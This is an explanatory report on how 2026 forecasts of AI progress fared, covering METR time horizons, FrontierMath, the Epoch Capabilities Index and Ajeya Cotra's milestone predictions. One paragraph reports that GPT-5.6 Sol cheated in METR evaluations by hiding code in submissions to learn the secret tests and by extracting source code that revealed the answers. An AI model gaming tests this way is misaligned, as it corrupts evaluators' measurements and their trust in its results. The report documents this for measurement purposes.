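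By July 2026, AI had probably closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from the company Cassi, which combines forecasts from several models, had matched them overall. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had probably reached parity too. The date superforecasters gave for AI to surpass them could still prove right, but only if AI takes more than a year to move from parity to the lead.

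The ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government limits on AI models. Murphy and colleagues intend to check whether the panelists who do best on questions that resolve soon hold different views about these more distant risks than the other panelists do. Too few forecasts have resolved so far to check this, and most of those underestimated progress, so a ranking based on them would mainly favor the panelists who expected the fastest progress.

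## Forecasts for the end of 2026 and where they stand

Many more benchmark forecasts fall due on 31 December 2026. By early December, AI systems had passed the main forecasts for FrontierMath's Tier 4 and METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI's composite index was rising at about the pace forecasters had expected.

### The AI 2026 survey

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated their survey in January 2026 and closed it on the 25th. AI Futures Project's announcement lists benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up work. Three of its questions measure AI ability in ways the 2025 survey didn't:

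- In mathematics, it asks for the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4. The 2025 question covered the three easier tiers.
- In software engineering, it asks how quickly METR's time horizon doubles.
- For general ability, it asks for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one number.

A doubling time and a composite index have no fixed maximum, so forecasts of them aren't capped at 100%, unlike the SWE-bench Verified forecasts.

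The announcement invited people to take part, so it contains no medians, but Manifold ran markets with the same questions and rules. One of these, *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, matches a survey question about a YouGov poll. The table shows the range that contained the traders' median on each of the three ability questions, and two forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

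| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecaster | Predicted | Latest value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Manifold, February | 60–70% | 100% | Passed |
| Doubling time of METR's horizon | Manifold, after Opus 4.6 | 3.5–4 months | About 3.6 months | On course |
| Highest ECI score | Manifold, March | 170–175 | Above 166 in October | Open |
| Highest ECI score | Cotra, January | 169 | Above 166 in October | On course |
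| METR's 50% time horizon | Cotra, January | 24 hours | About a work week | Passed |

#### Tier 4

In February, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 13% chance of a score of at least 80%. A few weeks later, after GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38% of the problems, Manifold put the chance at 16%. By June the chance had risen to 98.9%, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*. That month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Epoch AI released a corrected version of the test.

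The best score had been 18.8% in December 2025, and it then rose by 81 points. If the February median was about 64%, traders expected a gain of about 45 points, which gives a gain ratio of 0.56.

The correction makes this forecasting error hard to interpret. Epoch AI left 31 of the original 50 problems unchanged, so a model that solved exactly those would have scored 62% on the old test, slightly below the traders' median. Traders underestimated how well AI could do on sound problems, but their forecast might have looked very accurate on the uncorrected test.

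The survey's rules allow an updated version of comparable difficulty, so the corrected scores will probably count. Metaculus annulled a similar question with a September deadline (*What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*).

#### The doubling time

To resolve the doubling-time question, the organisers will take the models that set a record in the twelve months up to the latest record. They will fit a straight line to the natural logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope. One unusually high or low measurement affects the result less than it would if only the final horizon counted.

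A trader on Manifold calculated that the rule gave a doubling time of 3.7 months for the year before Claude Opus 4.6. The market's median was about 3.9 months, which would raise the time horizon from 4.8 hours in November 2025 to nearly 50 hours by the end of 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR may have fitted its trend to a longer period than the survey's twelve months, so the official answer could fall outside the traders' range.

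### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI 2025 survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.5 came out about thirteen months before the deadline. If the horizon doubles every d months, it will have grown to

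4.8 × 2^(13/d) hours

by the end of 2026. The forecast depends heavily on which past trend supplies d.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 7 months | 17 hours |
| Since 2023, METR's old estimate | 165 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2023, METR's revised estimate | 131 days | 39 hours |
| Fastest recent estimate | 3.5 months | 63 hours |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast to 24 because the recent trend might be faster. The panel's experts also stayed close to the long-run trend later, with a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the horizon at 80% success (Forecasting Research Institute).

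Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which used a larger set of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for the newer GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. With the revised doubling time and the revised estimate for Opus 4.5, the formula gives 43 hours. No new model had come out in between, so a forecaster who relied on METR's post-2023 trend would have moved from 25 hours to 43 only because the measurement had improved.

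Some people already thought progress was faster than that. *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year, but also showed a path on which growth slowed back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026.

#### The revision in March

METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February and corrected a statistical mistake on 3 March. On 5 March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, cited a horizon of about 12 hours and called her software forecasts "much too conservative". With ten months left in the year, she no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

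The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence for this by itself. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Opus 4.5 had scored about 5.3 hours on METR's revised tasks, so the interval was compatible with no progress since November.

Cotra relied more on particular tasks. METR estimated that 19 of its software tasks would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take one person weeks or months. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guessed that AI would exceed 100 hours on METR's kind of software task by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

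AI has since passed the original forecast but may not reach the revised one. In its November update, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon has doubled 3.1 times since Opus 4.5. Cotra's median implied 2.3 doublings, so the gain ratio is 0.76. The result is close to her 80th percentile, which is a moderate miss for a forecast made almost a year ahead.

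Going from 40 to 100 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the recent pace. GPT-6 Astra was out by early September, so the trend would reach 100 hours around the end of January 2027. A newer model could reach that level sooner, but METR would also have to measure it.

### What METR's tasks could measure

To find a 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that the AI usually solves and tasks that it usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of the harder ones. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken people 8 hours or less.

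For a rough estimate of this uncertainty, suppose an AI has a 50% chance of completing each of 19 long tasks. Its measured success rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points from chance alone. If success falls by 15 points with each doubling of task length, that error equals about three-quarters of a doubling in the estimated time horizon. The 95% interval would then run from roughly a third of the true horizon to nearly three times it.

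The interval for Opus 4.6 was even wider, spanning 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the pace METR now reports. The lengths of the long tasks were also less certain, because METR more often had to estimate how long a person would need to complete them.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR therefore could not confirm Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours with its existing tasks. In January, she had already described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as models it had not measured.

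Cheating was another obstacle to measurement. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

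Even for honest runs, the estimated time horizon depends on how task lengths are measured. METR (2026) estimated in March that capping task lengths at 8 hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10 to 15%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a larger effect from the human completion times. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and counting the failed ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For GPT-6 Astra, whose estimated horizon is 40 hours, the range would be 17 to 92 hours.

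The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that multiplies every human time by c adds log c to the logarithm of every horizon, so the line through the points moves up or down but keeps its slope. Such errors therefore affect the survey's doubling-time question much less than Cotra's forecast in hours. But METR may have assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks. The resulting error would grow with task length and could change the slope, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

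#### Are there any 100-hour tasks?

More tasks may not be enough, because long projects are usually collections of shorter ones. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could each do one. Cotra argues that much of a months-long software project can also be split among people, whereas one person has to do nearly all of an hour-long debugging task.

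If so, an AI that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might be able to take on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Its time horizon, measured in hours of work by one person, would then shoot up. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead of how long one person would. Cotra doubts that projects divide this cleanly, because people work better when they understand the whole. Splitting up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

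### METR's new tasks

METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five difficult tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

METR published its new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds some tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others with no single right answer.

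AI did much worse on the tasks that called for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a work week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software.

The new tasks let METR report a horizon well above 16 hours, but they may complicate the survey's question. Under its rules, a new task set counts only if it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as hard as old ones of the same length. If Eli Lifland, who decides the resolution, thinks the new tasks aren't comparably hard, he may have to use a chart that ended in May. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside plots of how closely human time tracks difficulty for AI, especially when a test grows to include longer tasks, and such plots would help him decide.

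In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, by which she meant that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. With less than a month left, that level of automation looks very unlikely.

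### The composite index

Cotra's forecast of 169 on the ECI has held up better than the one for METR's horizon. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in January, 154, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Extending that trend for another year gives 169.5, almost exactly her forecast.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Fable 5.1 was at 166, tied with Gemini 4 Argon and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 had gained two points although it was the same model. If GPT-6 Astra's score also rose by two points, it was at 168, and Cotra's gain ratio would be 15/14, or 1.07.

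Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by November. At the old pace, the index would gain about three points between late October and the end of the year, reaching about 170. Cotra's forecast would then be nearly exact, and the result would be at the bottom of the range that contained the Manifold median.

The index's scale may change before then. Epoch AI has changed the statistical model behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The survey will use the latest official scores, but under Manifold's copy of the rules, Lifland can adjust the scores or leave the question unresolved if they no longer mean the same thing.

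Cotra used different trends for her two forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* found that progress on the index had also roughly doubled in speed in early 2024. Cotra extended this faster pace for the index, but for the time horizon she started from the slower pace since 2019 and added a little. METR's revised trend since 2023 would have given her 39 to 43 hours, very close to the work week METR now reports, so her error on the horizon can be explained without a sudden acceleration in 2026.

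### Ten tasks and the 2026 Olympiad

Cotra also forecast ten things AI might be able to do by the end of 2026, giving five about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has her assessment as of 13 August, which she made with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Area | About 80% likely | In August | About 20% likely | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
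| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute video | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
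| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

The Olympiad forecast has the clearest result. In 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard, but none solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest. At the 2026 contest, held in Shanghai in July, several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42, so they solved the hardest problem, whichever it was. A forecast of 80% has a squared error of only 0.04 when the event happens.

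Whether the harder mathematics forecast has come true depends on how its wording is read. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Cotra first thought this met the forecast, but several people replied that AI couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper by itself. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, and considers the forecast "beaten in spirit".

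AI has also improved at Slay the Spire, a strategy card game. The August assessment cites an agent that won six of ten runs of the sequel at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. Mantell and Stewart report that by October the best models were winning over 90% of runs of Slay the Spire at base difficulty. A top player wins at much harder settings, so this forecast is still open.

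Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply that AI would reach five of the ten by the end of the year, four from the easier list and one from the harder. By mid-August, 60% of the way through the period, AI had reached about four, or 80% of the expected number, if the visual novel and the mathematics paper both count. That pace is a third faster than predicted, similar to her estimate.

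The estimate is fragile, though, because without the visual novel the count drops to three, which is exactly on schedule. The Olympiad result also doesn't measure speed, because the contest takes place every July and AI couldn't have passed that test in December. Cotra adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Her judgments by area are more informative than the average. She found mathematics well ahead of her forecasts, games a little ahead, and logistics and video roughly on schedule.
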